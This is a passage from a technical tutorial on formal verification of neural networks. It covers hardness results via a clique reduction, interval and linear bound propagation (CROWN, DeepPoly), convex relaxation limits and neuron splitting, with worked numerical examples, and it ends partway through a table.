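Applied to the puzzle networks above, the hypothesis directly rules out verification in time $2^{o(d)}$ times a polynomial in $N$. So some exponential growth in the number of inputs is unavoidable. The clique result goes further, because under the same hypothesis no algorithm runs in time

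$$\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$$

for any function $\rho$. The number of inputs must therefore appear in the exponent of the network's size, as it does in region enumeration.

The limit concerns only how the exponent grows, so it does not rule out faster algorithms. An algorithm that took $N^{d/10}$ steps would be consistent with it and would be a major advance for a problem with 6 or 12 inputs.

### From cliques to networks

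The proof must encode a graph with any number of nodes in a network with only $k$ inputs. It starts from a version of the clique problem called Multicolored Clique, in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain exactly one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node of that colour.

Each node gets a whole number as its label. The labels form a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, in which no two pairs have the same sum. An edge can then be identified by the sum of its endpoints' labels.

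The network is a sum of narrow spikes, each built from three ReLUs:

$$s(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(8z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(16z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(8z-1)$$

This function is 1 at $z = 0$, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side, and stays at 0 from there on. There are two kinds of spike:

- For each node, there is a spike in the input for its colour, centred on the node's label.
- For each edge, there is a spike in the sum of the two inputs for its colours, centred on the sum of the two labels. It is twice as wide, so it reaches 0 at a distance of 1/4.

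A graph with node set $V$ and edge set $E$ therefore needs $3(|V|+|E|)$ ReLUs in one hidden layer. The spikes for one colour don't overlap, and neither do those for one pair of colours, so each colour and each pair contributes at most 1, and the output can't exceed $k + \binom{k}{2}$.

Suppose a graph has two red nodes labelled 1 and 2, two green nodes labelled 4 and 8, and two blue nodes labelled 13 and 21, with edges 1–4, 1–13, 4–13, 2–8 and 8–21. Encoding this graph takes 33 ReLUs. At the input $(1, 4, 13)$, all three node spikes and all three edge spikes are at their peak, and the output is 6. At $(2, 8, 21)$, the output is 5 because there is no edge between 2 and 21. If we delete the edge 1–13, the graph has no three-coloured clique left, and the maximum over all inputs falls to 5.

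It remains to show that inputs between labels can't push the output above $k + \binom{k}{2} - 1$ unless the graph contains a clique. If the output exceeds this threshold, every colour and every pair of colours must contribute something positive. Each input then lies within 1/8 of some node's label, so the sum of any two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two labels. All other edge spikes for that pair of colours are centred on different whole numbers and are zero at this sum, so the positive contribution can come only from an edge between those two nodes. Since this holds for every pair, the selected nodes form a clique.

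The maximum is $k + \binom{k}{2}$ if a clique exists, and at most $k + \binom{k}{2} - 1$ if not. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs would find small cliques just as fast.

### Why a small tolerance does not help

The gap of 1 between the two cases doesn't shrink as the graph grows. Suppose dReal is asked whether the output can reach $k + \binom{k}{2}$, with its default tolerance of 0.001. It must answer "δ-sat" if there is a clique and "unsat" if there isn't, because without a clique the output stays at least 1 below the target. The tolerance is too small to permit a wrong answer, so the lower bound applies to dReal as well as to exact solvers.

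This assumes that the solver receives the network as a single formula in the network's inputs. If every neuron has its own variable, dReal relaxes the equation for each neuron as well, and these errors can add up. The tolerance then has to be smaller than about $1/(3(|V|+|E|))$, which takes only a few more digits to write down and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

Allowing an error relative to the size of the output doesn't help either. Subtracting $k + \binom{k}{2} - 1$ from the output makes the maximum 1 if there is a clique and zero or less otherwise. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 of the true maximum would still have the right sign, which is enough to tell whether there is a clique. Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is therefore both NP-hard and W[1]-hard.

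### How much of the blame belongs to boxes

On the clique networks, plain interval bisection performs about as well as the theory allows. With a threshold halfway between the two possible maxima, the margin is at least 0.5 when there is no clique. The absolute path weights add up to $C = 32(|V|+|E|)$, and the labels need to grow no faster than about $|V|^3$. By the convergence argument, the number of boxes is then at most roughly

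$$\left(64\,|V|^3\,(|V|+|E|)\right)^{d}$$

This is a polynomial in the size of the network raised to the power $d$. Region enumeration has a smaller exponent, which is also proportional to $d$.

Boxes do much worse when $C$ grows exponentially with depth. In the rotation network, every two additional layers double $C$, which quadruples the number of boxes, although the network has only two inputs and one linear region. No complexity result implies that this growth is unavoidable.

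By the same calculation, the clique result doesn't apply if $C/m$ stays below a fixed limit as networks grow. The number of boxes is then at most about $(C/m)^d$, which is bounded by a function of $d$ alone, so interval bisection is a fixed-parameter algorithm. $C/m$ has no such limit for the clique networks because their labels spread over an ever longer range. If we rescale the inputs to $[0,1]$, their spikes become steeper as the graph grows, while the margin stays the same.

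### Deep networks with very few inputs

Verification stays hard with one input if the network can be deep. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard for networks with one input and one output. Froese and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of layers must also appear in the exponent of the running time when the number of inputs is fixed. An algorithm therefore can't remove either factor from the exponent $(\ell-1)d$ in general.

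Depth can replace inputs because one real number can hold many bits, which successive layers can read one at a time. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) use this to simulate a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with a ReLU network that has four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. They encode the tape as a base-4 number using only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with 1 and those that begin with 3, so a continuous function can tell them apart.

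A verifier has to consider every point of the input box, but almost none of these points encodes a valid tape. The network therefore uses one of its four values as a flag that rises above zero and stays there once the simulated machine reads an invalid digit. An accepted input that leaves the flag at zero corresponds to a real computation, so verifying networks of width 4 is NP-complete when their depth is unlimited. If the same network runs repeatedly with no limit on the number of steps, like a controller in a feedback loop, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever reaches a given region.

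### Architectures with fewer regions

Ferlez and Shoukry looked for networks whose regions are easy to list. For one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, they prove that the running time grows no faster than $n^{d+2}$ times the time needed to solve a linear program, if the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the constraints are fixed.

A similar result holds for two-level lattice networks, which can be deep but have a special structure. Such a network computes $N$ linear functions of the inputs, takes the minimum over each of $M$ groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The order of the $N$ values determines which function gives the output, and two values can change order only where they are equal, so it is enough to cut the input space along the $N(N-1)/2$ hyperplanes where two of the functions agree. For a fixed input dimension $d$, the running time is polynomial in $N$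 and $M$, with $N$ raised to the power $2d+3$.

In tests on random networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions, the time to list all the regions grew polynomially. With 64 functions, there are 2,016 hyperplanes, which form at most about two million regions. With five inputs, the same number of hyperplanes could form nearly $3 \cdot 10^{14}$ regions.

Every ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but doing so does not avoid the worst case in general, because a deep network can contain exponentially many different linear functions and the lattice network needs all of them. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their bounds relate the running time to the size of the network, not to the complexity of the function it computes.

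### Smooth activations

Counting linear regions doesn't work for tanh or sigmoid networks, because they have none. Exact verification may not be possible for them, since it is equivalent to an open problem about the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018), which studies control systems with sigmoid networks, notes that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

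Allowing a tolerance removes this difficulty, but the problem remains hard. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of a forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. In between, it may give either answer. They prove that this version is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations.

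Froese and colleagues prove their lower bound for ReLU networks, but the clique construction also works with tanh. Two steep tanh neurons can replace each spike:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(a\left(z+\tfrac18\right)\right) - \tanh\!\left(a\left(z-\tfrac18\right)\right)\right]$$

For large $a$, this bump is close to 1 near $z = 0$, about 1/2 at a distance of 1/8, and close to 0 further away. An input that gets a non-negligible contribution from a node's bump therefore lies at most slightly more than 1/8 from that node's label. If two nodes selected this way have no edge between them, all the edge bumps for their colours are centred at least 1 away from the sum of the two labels, so they contribute almost nothing. The gap between graphs with and without a clique thus stays close to 1, which is far larger than dReal's default tolerance, and $a$ needs to grow only logarithmically with the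 network's size. Tanh networks with few inputs are therefore no easier in the worst case.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these lower bounds concern the hardest networks of a given size. The clique networks consist of narrow spikes at specially chosen positions, and the proof gives no reason to think that training produces similar networks. The bounds are also asymptotic, so they don't give a minimum running time for any particular network, such as a controller with six inputs and 300 neurons.

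For that controller, the amount of computation depends on how many neurons are unstable in the input box, how large the margin is, and how much of the interval width comes from path contributions that cancel. The theorems don't determine these quantities. A verifier can't change the first two without changing the network or the property, but it can account for much of the cancellation by computing tighter bounds.

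## Linear bounds that keep track of the inputs

Linear bound propagation reduces the dependency problem by passing linear functions of the inputs, rather than intervals, from layer to layer. When a weighted sum combines these functions, terms in the same input cancel as they do in the network. The method substitutes the input ranges only at the end.

### Carrying formulas forward

ReluVal, the verifier presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, works through the network from the first layer to the last. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are the distance $x$ to another aircraft, in $[4,6]$, and its angle of approach $y$, in $[1,5]$. One hidden ReLU receives $2x+3y$ and another receives $x+y$. The steering angle is the difference between their outputs and must not exceed 20.

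The interval rules give $[11,27] - [5,11] = [0,22]$, which doesn't prove the property. ReluVal keeps the formulas instead. Both ReLUs are active on the whole box, so the output is

$$(2x+3y) - (x+y) = x + 2y$$

with the exact range $[6,16]$. Plain intervals get the upper bound down to 20 only after bisecting the range of $y$.

Because the output of an unstable ReLU is not a linear function of the inputs, ReluVal uses a plain interval for that neuron, and later layers treat the neuron as independent of everything else. In the paper's tests, symbolic intervals still reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

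### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

A better way to handle an unstable neuron is to enclose its curve between two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. Since both lines are functions of $z$, they preserve some of the neuron's dependence on the inputs.

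Affine arithmetic gives both lines the slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ and describes the gap between them with a new variable:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \lambda z + e, \qquad 0 \le e \le \lambda |l|$$

Later layers keep this variable, so an error cancels when it reaches a neuron along two paths with opposite signs. The combinations of values that a layer can take then form a zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with flat faces, such as the tilted square in the rotation example. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier of this kind for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks.

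Lines with different slopes can fit the curve more closely than parallel lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets the lower line's slope $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the curve. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified robustness up to an average change of 0.00169 per pixel. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, reached 0.00134.

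A line can also give a worse bound than an interval. On $[-1,2]$, the lower line with slope 1 allows a ReLU output of −1, although the output is never negative. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analyses a method that computes both kinds of bound for each neuron and keeps the tighter one.

### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts at the output and works back to the inputs. So does DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, developed independently. An upper bound takes these steps:

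1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace every neuron with one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line. If its coefficient is negative, use the lower line.
3. Insert the formula for each neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. Then set each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range, and each input with a negative one to the bottom.

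For a lower bound, the choices in steps 2 and 4 are reversed. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the method must first use the same procedure to bound the input of every hidden neuron, layer by layer.

Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs in $[-1,1]$. Its first two layers are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

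The first two neurons both have inputs in $[-2,2]$. Their lower line is zero, and their upper line is half the input plus 1. In the sum $h_1 + h_2$ both coefficients are positive, so

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + 1 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The interval bound is 4, but the true maximum is 2. In the difference $h_1 - h_2$, the coefficient of $h_2$ is negative, so we use its lower line under the sign rule. This gives an upper bound of $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1 \le 2$, which matches the true maximum.

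Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, use the same two layers to compare forward and backward propagation. These are the upper bounds on $h_3 + h_4$:

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 6 |
| Lines carried forward | 5 |
| Lines substituted backwards | 4.5 |
| True maximum | 4 |

The forward method bounds $h_3$ and $h_4$ separately and then adds the results. Its bound on $h_3$ uses the upper line of $h_2$, while its bound on $h_4$ uses the lower line of $h_2$. One neuron can't be at both extremes at once, so this is the dependency problem again, now between neurons. The backward method first collects the terms. Since $h_1+h_2$ is never negative, $h_3$ equals it, and

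$$h_3 + h_4 \;\le\; (h_1+h_2) + \tfrac12(h_1-h_2) + 1 \;=\; 1.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 + 1$$

Now $h_2$ has a single coefficient and gets a single line.

For the same reason, the property should be part of the network. In Singh and colleagues' example, the outputs are $h_3+h_4+1$ and $h_4$, and the task is to prove that the first is larger. Separate bounds give $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0,2]$, which overlap. If we instead substitute the two expressions into the difference, $h_4$ cancels and leaves $h_3 + 1$, which is at least 1.

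### What the extra precision costs

For a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, IBP needs on the order of $mn^2$ operations, while Zhang and colleagues give $m^2n^3$ for CROWN. CROWN needs more because its backward substitution multiplies whole weight matrices, where IBP applies each matrix to two vectors, and because it repeats the substitution from every layer to find that layer's bounds. For six layers of 500 neurons, CROWN needs about $mn = 3{,}000$ times as many operations as IBP.

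Running times differ much less than this suggests, at least for forward propagation. Szász and Bánhelyi measured 0.042 seconds for plain intervals and 0.076 seconds for symbolic propagation on a regularly trained network of that size. On a graphics processor, the times were 0.0012 and 0.0046 seconds, respectively. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

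Kouvaros and colleagues reduce the computation needed for backward substitution without loosening the bounds. At each layer on the way back, they insert rough formulas from a quick forward pass to get a provisional bound. If this bound already shows that a neuron is stable, they stop substituting for it, because its ReLU needs no relaxation. This reduced computation by up to 40% on large image classifiers, but by little or nothing on small networks.

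Rounding needs more care here than in interval arithmetic, because the coefficients of the lines also contain rounding errors. DeepPoly accounts for these errors. Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin does not, so its results are not strict proofs for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Szász and Bánhelyi describe how affine arithmetic can handle rounding errors, either by storing every coefficient as an interval or by adding an error term after each operation.

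### Layers that become exact

If a ReLU is active on the whole box, its upper and lower lines are both $z$. Substituting through a network of such neurons multiplies the signed weight matrices together before taking absolute values, which gives the true radius $|W_L \cdots W_1|\, r$ from the layer formula. The bounds are also exact for inactive neurons, because both lines are zero.

In the network of 20 rotating layers, linear bounds are exact at every layer, so one box is enough to verify the property, whereas interval search would need an estimated 2.4 million. The second input has a coefficient of zero in these bounds, but interval search has to split it as finely as the first.

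Linear bounds also settle one of the zero-margin cases on which interval search runs forever. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[0,1]$, both neurons are active and the difference of their formulas is exactly zero. On $[-1,2]$, however, the neurons are unstable and the search still doesn't end. Repeated halving never puts a boundary at the kink at zero, so one box always contains the kink, and its lower bound is always negative. Splitting at the kink, as neuron splitting does, would end the search in one step.

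### The tanh network again

If the input range is positive, the tanh curve bends downwards, so over that range it lies above the secant (the line joining its two ends) and below any tangent. CROWN therefore uses the secant as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line. If the range is negative, the secant is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If the range includes zero, each line passes through one end of the curve and is tangent to it on the other side of zero.

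Take $y = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$ on $[0.1, 0.3]$, and suppose we want to prove that $y$ is positive. The interval rules give

$$[0.197,\,0.537] - [0.100,\,0.291] = [-0.094,\; 0.437]$$

which leaves the sign open. For the linear lower bound, the first neuron has a positive coefficient and gets its secant, while the second has a negative coefficient and gets its tangent. With the tangent at the midpoint,

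$$\tanh(2x) \ge 0.1974 + 1.6984\,(x-0.1), \qquad \tanh(x) \le 0.1974 + 0.9610\,(x-0.2)$$

The difference between these lines rises with $x$, so its minimum is at $x = 0.1$, where it equals 0.096. The upper bound uses the first neuron's tangent and the second neuron's secant, which gives 0.260. The true range is $[0.098, 0.246]$. Both methods bound the two neurons separately, but the lines also show that both neurons rise with $x$, which proves that $y$ is positive.

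The advantage grows as the box shrinks. This table shows by how much each upper bound exceeds the true maximum when we repeatedly keep the right half of the box:

| Box | Interval error | Linear error |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.3] | 0.192 | 0.0140 |
| [0.2, 0.3] | 0.094 | 0.0037 |
| [0.25, 0.3] | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

Each halving divides the interval error by about two and the linear error by nearly four.

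The same lines shorten the search worked by hand earlier for a proof that $y < 0.4$ on $[0,1]$. The linear upper bound on the whole box is 0.420, which is slightly too high. After one bisection, the upper bounds on the two halves are 0.393 and 0.353, which completes the proof. This takes three evaluations, compared with fifteen for interval bounds with bisection.

### How fast the error shrinks

The factor of four follows from the curvature of tanh. If a curve's second derivative is never larger than $M$ in absolute value, a secant across an interval of width $w$ is at most $Mw^2/8$ away from the curve. The second derivative of tanh reaches at most $4/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.770$, so

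$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{0.770}{8}\,w^2 \;\approx\; 0.096\,w^2$$

The error of the tangent at the midpoint has the same limit, because every point is within $w/2$ of where the tangent touches the curve. For the first neuron on $[0.1,0.3]$, where $w = 0.4$, the limit is 0.0154 and the tangent's actual error at the right end is 0.0140. When the input range includes zero, the constant in this argument is larger, but the gap still shrinks at least as fast as $w^2$.

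In a network of tanh neurons, each neuron's input range is at most a fixed multiple of the box width, so each gap is at most a constant times the square of that width. Each gap reaches the output multiplied by the neuron's coefficient after substitution, which is also bounded. Adding up these contributions gives an error of at most $Kw^2$, where $w$ is now the box width. Linear bounds on tanh networks therefore have convergence order 2, which halves the exponent in the basic box count.

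Cancellation also reduces the constant $K$. For a small box, a neuron's coefficient is close to the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron, in which positive and negative paths cancel. The corresponding factor in interval arithmetic is a sum of absolute path weights. But the gaps of different neurons still add up in absolute value, so $K$ tends to grow with the number of neurons.

ReLU networks behave differently. The upper line of an unstable ReLU is furthest from the curve at $z = 0$, where the gap is

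$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u-l} \;\le\; \frac{w}{4}$$

with equality when zero is in the middle of the range. The lower line can be off by up to $w/2$ at one end when its slope is 0 or 1. Halving the box only halves these gaps, so the bounds have order 1, as intervals do. However, this applies only to boxes where some neuron switches on or off. On all sufficiently small boxes without a kink, the linear bounds are exact.

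This removes roughly one dimension from the search. In an $n$-dimensional input space, the points where a given neuron switches form a surface of dimension $n-1$. Boxes near such a surface have to be narrow, but boxes further away can be about as wide as their distance from it. With a margin of $m$ throughout the region and a fixed number of such surfaces, the number of boxes grows roughly like $(K/m)^{n-1}$ instead of $(K/m)^n$. For 12 inputs and $K/m = 100$, this reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 100 but still leaves about $10^{22}$, unless the tighter bounds also reduce $K$.

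### What relaxing one neuron at a time leaves out

The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle enclosed by the upper line and the two lower lines, $0$ and $z$. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron because the number of combinations would otherwise double with every neuron in a sum. A linear program can use all the triangles at once and gives the best bound that this relaxation allows, but it requires much more computation.

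In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this best bound would help. They spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the relaxed problems exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, with and without robust training. For each network, they measured the gap between the robustness the verifiers could prove and the upper limit set by PGD, an attack that searches for misclassified inputs. The exact solutions did not narrow this gap significantly more than the fast verifiers already had. Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier.

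Singh and colleagues' small network shows where the barrier comes from. At the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both first-layer neurons receive 1, and each neuron's triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The relaxed maximum of $h_1 + h_2$ is therefore 3, although the true maximum is 2, and changing the lines or the linear program solver can't lower it. A neuron's actual output meets the upper edge of its triangle only at the ends of its input range, and the two neurons can't both be at the upper end.

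There are two ways past the barrier, and both give the exact bound here. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but describes its output in terms of all the values that feed it, instead of only their weighted sum. Since neither input exceeds 1 in absolute value,

$$h_1 \le 1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 \le 1 - x_2$$

and adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. The paper's fast algorithm based on this idea outperformed the best possible method within the barrier.

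A multi-neuron relaxation instead uses constraints on several neurons together. The inputs of $h_1$ and $h_2$, written $z_1$ and $z_2$, can only lie in the tilted square with corners $(\pm2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm2)$. On this square,

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(z_1+z_2) + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 1$$

This holds at all four corners, and since the left side is convex, it holds everywhere in between. Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same formula with 2 in place of 1.

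Finding such constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split, since both tasks require finding the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. In tests with fully connected networks on MNIST, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems than the standard version and took 17% less time. They compared their approach only with Marabou's own methods, not with other verifiers.

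### Errors that build up with depth

Linear bounds get looser in deeper networks. The gap at an unstable neuron widens the bounds on later neurons, which makes more of them unstable, and each of these adds its own gap. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, attribute this loosening to dependencies between variables. Their solver, DPNeurifyFV, gives some of the unstable neurons fresh variables, much as affine arithmetic does.

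Suppose a neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, later appears once with the coefficient 1 and once with −1. Forward propagation with the lines $0$ and $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$ bounds $h - h$ by $[-1,1]$. With a fresh variable for $h$, the two terms cancel exactly. Each new variable makes the formulas longer, so DPNeurifyFV uses a heuristic to choose which neurons get one. It also splits the inputs and is designed for networks with few inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Kern and colleagues report shorter running times than other leading tools.

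The amount of build-up depends strongly on the size of the box. Szász and Bánhelyi measured these average output widths for input intervals of width 0.02 and 0.1:

| Layers × neurons | Training | Intervals, 0.02 | Affine, 0.02 | Intervals, 0.1 | Affine, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | regular | 9.62 | 1.06 | 53.41 | 28.48 |
| 4 × 1024 | regular | 1,088.51 | 9.35 | 5,385.14 | 843.41 |
| 6 × 500 | regular | 35.15 | 0.19 | 315.58 | 131.77 |
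| 6 × 500 | robust (0.1) | 96.23 | 0.06 | 444.36 | 15.67 |

For the regularly trained network with six layers, affine arithmetic gives bounds about 185 times tighter than intervals on the small boxes but only 2.4 times tighter on the large ones. Linear bounds therefore work best with splitting, which makes the boxes small enough for most neurons to be stable.

The symbolic widths from the same paper, which the earlier comparison with plain intervals used, are harder to interpret. On the larger boxes, the six-layer network has a width of 0.41 with the symbolic method and 131.77 with affine arithmetic. Yet Szász and Bánhelyi give algebraically equivalent formulas for the two methods, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By the affine figures, which are more cautious, plain intervals were about 5 to 1,600 times wider than linear bounds on the small boxes.

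### Products of variables

Some properties multiply quantities that depend on the inputs. For a Lyapunov function in continuous time, for example, the condition multiplies the slope of $V$ by the speed of the system. A product of two linear functions isn't linear, so it needs a relaxation too. If $p$ and $q$ have midpoints $p_0$ and $q_0$ and widths $w_p$ and $w_q$, then

$$pq = p_0 q + q_0 p - p_0 q_0 + (p-p_0)(q-q_0)$$

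The last term lies within $\pm w_p w_q/4$, and replacing it with that interval leaves a linear function. The error shrinks quadratically, as it does for tanh. On large boxes the bounds can still be very loose, because the replacement ignores any connection between $p$ and $q$. For $x \cdot x$ on $[-1,1]$ it gives $[-1,1]$, the same as interval multiplication, although the true range is $[0,1]$.

### Choosing better lines

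The line that encloses the smallest area isn't always the best for a given property. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12 x$ equals $\tfrac12|x|$, so its minimum on $[-1,1]$ is zero. Bounding ReLU below by a line of slope 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5 for this function, but a slope of $\tfrac12$ gives zero.

Many verifiers therefore treat the slopes as adjustable and improve them with gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without affecting soundness. For tanh, a verifier can adjust the point where the tangent touches the curve. In the proof that $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x) < 0.4$ on $[0,1]$, the first neuron's input ranges from 0 to 2, and the tangent at the midpoint 1 gave a bound of 0.420. Moving the point to 1.05 lowers the bound to 0.390, which is below 0.4 and so proves the inequality on the whole box without bisection.

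The best line also depends on which end of the output range matters. When tanh's input interval is positive, DeepPoly uses an upper line that touches the curve at the interval's right end. For the same function on $[0.1,0.3]$, this gives $[0.089, 0.246]$. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is looser than with midpoint tangents.

### Curved bounds

Polynomials can follow an activation function more closely than straight lines can. Zhang and colleagues extended CROWN with quadratic bounds, which were among the tightest they tested on small two-layer networks. But in deeper networks, the bound's degree doubles each time it passes through another quadratic.

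In *BERN-NN-IBF*, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues write polynomials in Bernstein form, where a polynomial's values on a box always lie between its smallest and largest coefficients, so finding a bound requires no optimisation. But a full table of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With quadratics in three successive layers, the degree in each input can reach 8, giving $9^6 = 531{,}441$ coefficients for six inputs and about $2.8 \cdot 10^{11}$ for 12. They therefore store the polynomials in a more compact form. They report tighter bounds than those from the linear methods in the tool that won the field's annual verifier competition.

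At a kink, curved bounds reduce the error but don't make it shrink faster. When zero is in the middle of a ReLU's input range, the quadratic

$$\frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2}{2w} + \frac{w}{8}$$

is an upper bound whose largest gap is $w/8$, half that of the straight line. A ReLU looks the same at every magnification around zero, so for polynomials of any fixed degree the best possible gap remains proportional to $w$.

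## Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Relaxing a ReLU always leaves some error at its kink. Neuron splitting removes that error by dividing the problem at the kink, so that the neuron is active in one part and inactive in the other. The size of the search depends on the number of unstable neurons, and only indirectly on the number of inputs.

### Fixing a neuron's phase

To split an unstable neuron with input $z$, the verifier creates two subproblems, one with $z \le 0$ (inactive) and one with $z \ge 0$ (active). The neuron is linear in each, so it needs no relaxation. Every input in the box satisfies at least one of the two conditions, so proving the property in both subproblems proves it for the whole box.

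Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a small network as a running example. Its inputs lie in $[-2,2]$, and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5:

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$$

The output equals $-|x_1+x_2|$, so its true minimum is −4. Plain intervals let both ReLUs reach 4 at once and give a lower bound of −8. Splitting the first neuron creates two cases. That neuron is zero when $x_1+x_2 \le 0$, and the other is zero when $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$. The bound is −4 in both cases, which completes the proof.

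Bisecting the inputs takes four boxes here, and the difference grows quickly with more inputs. Let the network add up $n$ inputs instead of two, and let the threshold be $-(2n+1)$, just below the true minimum of $-2n$. As long as the sum can have either sign, the interval bound is minus the total of the box's side lengths. This total starts at $4n$, and bisecting an input for the first time lowers it by 2, so the solver has to bisect all $n$ inputs. That makes $2^n$ boxes, or more than a million for 20 inputs, while neuron splitting still needs only two subproblems. (Linear bounds prove this property without any splitting, because the input terms cancel when one adds the two upper lines.)

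The condition on $z$ also restricts the inputs. A split on a first-layer neuron cuts the box along a hyperplane, while the cut for a deeper neuron bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. The remaining region is usually not a box, and a bound computed over the whole original box would ignore the restriction.

The verifier αβ-CROWN takes the restriction into account with Lagrange multipliers. Suppose we want an upper bound on $x_1+x_2$ in the inactive case, where $x_1+x_2 \le 0$. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

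$$x_1+x_2 \;\le\; (x_1+x_2) - \beta\,(x_1+x_2)$$

because the subtracted term is never positive. Over the whole box, the right-hand side is at most 4 if $\beta = 0$, but it is exactly 0 if $\beta = 1$. The verifier can search for a good $\beta$ by gradient descent, as it does for the slopes of the lines, and every non-negative value gives a valid bound.

### How large the search can get

Once the verifier fixes the phase of every unstable neuron, the network is linear on the remaining region, so a linear program finds the network's exact minimum there. With $N$ unstable neurons there are at most $2^N$ such regions, so the search always ends, even when the margin is zero.

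A network with 300 unstable ReLUs has $2^{300} \approx 2 \cdot 10^{90}$ combinations of phases, but most of them cannot occur because their phases contradict each other. Take three neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$. If one is active, every neuron before it in this list must be active too, so only four of the eight combinations can occur. A layer of 50 neurons with two inputs has at most 1,276 possible combinations out of $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$, by the cell count used for region enumeration.

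A verifier benefits from such dependencies only if it detects them. It can recompute the other neurons' bounds after each split, which may show that some neurons have become stable, or it can use a linear program to test whether any input satisfies all the conditions. Reluplex and Planet, two early verifiers that split neurons, also analyse conflicts. When they find a combination of phases that can't lead to a violation, they record it and skip it in the rest of the search.

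The search also discards a subproblem as soon as its bound is good enough, often long before all neurons are fixed. For the earlier example with

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

and inputs in $[-1,1]$, linear bounds limit $h_1+h_2$ to 3, although the true maximum is 2. To prove that the sum stays below 2.5, the search takes these steps:

| Phases fixed so far | Upper bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Outcome |
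|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split $h_1$ |
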